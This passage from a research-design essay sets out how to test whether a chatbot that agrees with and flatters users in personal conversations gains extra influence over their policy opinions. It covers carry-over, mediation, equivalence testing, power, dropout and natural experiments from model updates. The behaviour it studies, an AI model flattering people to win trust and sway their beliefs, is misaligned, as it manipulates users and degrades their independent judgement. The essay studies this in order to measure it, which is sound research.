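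However, one question can affect the answer to the next. If the size of this carry-over depends on which version people see first, the combined estimate is wrong by half the difference. Liu and Zhang added an artificial carry-over of 0.20 points to one of the two orders, and the usual test did not detect it. They also report that Jordan and colleagues, in much larger experiments, found smaller effects with repeated measurements than with single ones.

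In a spillover experiment, the chatbot might argue against something Ruth cares about in the second question and lose her goodwill for the other six. The benefit of agreement could also wear off between the first question and the last. Either would make the extra influence look smaller than it was at the start. Researchers can randomise the question order and analyse the first question separately, since no earlier question could have affected it. Liu and Zhang also recommend reporting how large the carry-over would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

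Ruth can usefully take part in only one version of stage one. If the chatbot agreed with her about the quarrel, she would still remember that when a neutral one discussed it with her afterwards.

### Finding out why people moved

If agreement does make the chatbot more influential, researchers will want to know whether trust was the reason. The usual approach is mediation analysis. Researchers would test whether agreement raised trust and whether people with more trust followed the chatbot more, then use both results to estimate how much of the effect went through trust.

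The weakness is that the researchers assign agreement at random but not trust. Some people may be both trusting and easy to persuade, which would link trust to persuasion even if raising someone's trust had no effect. Asking about trust before the probes could also make people think about whether to trust the chatbot, while asking afterwards could measure trust that the answers created.

Mediators also overlap. In Ibrahim and colleagues' long trial, feeling understood accounted for 59% of the effect on where people wanted to go for advice, helpfulness for 48% and positive mood for 34%. These figures add up to 141%, so they can't be separate shares of one effect. Someone who feels understood will probably also find the conversation helpful and enjoy it.

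Users' ratings of a chatbot may not identify whose priorities changed. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, seven measures of participants' opinions of the chatbot together explained 7.5% of the variation in how far their priorities shifted, which was not statistically significant.

A better test would change trust directly. Before stage two, the researchers could show a random half of participants the chatbot's real record of accuracy on similar policy questions. If Ruth was using its verdict on her sister as a clue to its competence, the record should largely replace that clue, and the extra influence should shrink. If the extra influence stayed the same, a more likely explanation would be that she liked the chatbot or felt less need to argue.

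### Showing that an effect is absent

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there is no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one. In an equivalence test, researchers state in advance the smallest effect they would care about, for example 3 points of extra influence. They then test whether the true effect is below +3 and whether it is above −3. If both tests are significant, they can say that any effect is smaller than the one they cared about.

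The researchers would test whether the estimate, plus or minus its 90% margin of error, stays between −3 and +3 points. With 1,850 people and eight probes each, the margin would be about 1.8 points. An estimate of 0.5 would pass, with a range from −1.3 to 2.3. An estimate of 1.5 would not, because its range would run from −0.3 to 3.3, and the experiment could then rule out neither zero nor an effect larger than 3. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero, the researchers would need about 2,020 people.

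The choice of 3 points matters because a smaller effect could pass the equivalence test and still be important to a company or government that wanted to influence millions of users. Comparing Bonomi's results with those on warnings suggested that agreement might make a chatbot only 5% to 9% more persuasive, which would widen a 9-point gap by at most 0.8 points. The researchers would need about 25,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, even if each person answered eight probes.

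### A version lasting several weeks

Researchers could test whether the effect builds up by adding probe questions to a trial like Ibrahim and colleagues', which had 12 conversations over three weeks. Participants would answer new probes each week and again a month after the trial. The chatbot's extra influence should grow from week to week if trust accumulates, and shrink if people get used to praise.

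The probes should also come at random times within each week, so that some participants answer them straight after a personal conversation and others on a day without one. An effect that appeared only in the first group would probably reflect a passing mood, while an effect in both would suggest a lasting change in how people saw the chatbot.

Some participants drop out of long trials. In Ibrahim and colleagues' AI groups, 15.7% didn't finish all the sessions. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 2,200 people for 1,850 to finish. It would be worse if dropout rates differed between groups. If people whose chatbot challenged them were more likely to leave, those who stayed would be unusually tolerant of disagreement, and the challenging chatbot would look more influential than it was. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between their groups.

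### Model updates and platform logs

Companies sometimes change a model for some users and not for others, which unintentionally creates something close to an experiment. The usual method for analyzing such cases is difference-in-differences. Suppose some users get a more agreeable model a month before the rest. The share who ask for a source after an answer about public policy then falls from 20% to 15% in that group, and from 20% to 18% among those still waiting. The new model's estimated effect is the extra fall of 3 percentage points, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

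Researchers have already used this method to study AI. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses a US export control directive that cut off all access to the model Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026. It compares the work of programmers who had used the model with the work of those who never had. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy, during its temporary ban on ChatGPT, with developers in France and Portugal. Developers in these countries may have differed in other ways, so the researchers matched those who had similar profiles and activity before the ban.

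Logs can record both what people write and what happens next, without anyone knowing that they are in a study. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used logs from a platform that launched an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada, with Australia as the comparison. The tool changed how people wrote their petitions but not how the petitions fared.

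An ordinary update is a seriously flawed test of spillover because a more agreeable model will probably be more agreeable about rents as well as about sisters. It may also differ in many other ways, as OpenAI's April 2025 update did. If users then accept more of its answers on housing, the reason may be that those answers changed. Logs also don't record what people believe. Ruth may stop asking for sources because she trusts the chatbot, because its answers now include them, or because she has lost interest.

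A company could solve most of these problems by running the experiment deliberately, with users' consent. It would vary how much the chatbot agrees with people in personal conversations and leave its answers on every other subject unchanged. It would also have to keep the personal conversations out of the chatbot's memory when it answered questions on other subjects. The company could then give some of the users a short survey about housing, transport and other subjects on which the chatbot had never flattered them.

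### What would refute the hypothesis

With this many outcomes, at least one is likely to look significant by chance. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The researchers should therefore name one main outcome in advance. The best choice is the chatbot's extra influence on opinions about the far probes.

A null result would be informative only if participants noticed that the agreeable chatbot agreed with them, and if the chatbot's answers changed people's beliefs even after a neutral conversation. If nobody in any group changed their mind about rent control, the experiment couldn't show whether agreement made the chatbot more persuasive.

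If those conditions held, the hypothesis would fail if the extra influence on far probes, checking, framing, behaviour and the weight given to advice all passed the equivalence test, both straight after the quarrel and after several weeks of use. It would also fail if influence fell after a challenge but didn't rise after agreement, because people would be punishing disagreement rather than rewarding flattery. If people moved less towards the agreeable chatbot's side than towards the neutral one's, they would be discounting its advice because it had flattered them, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.
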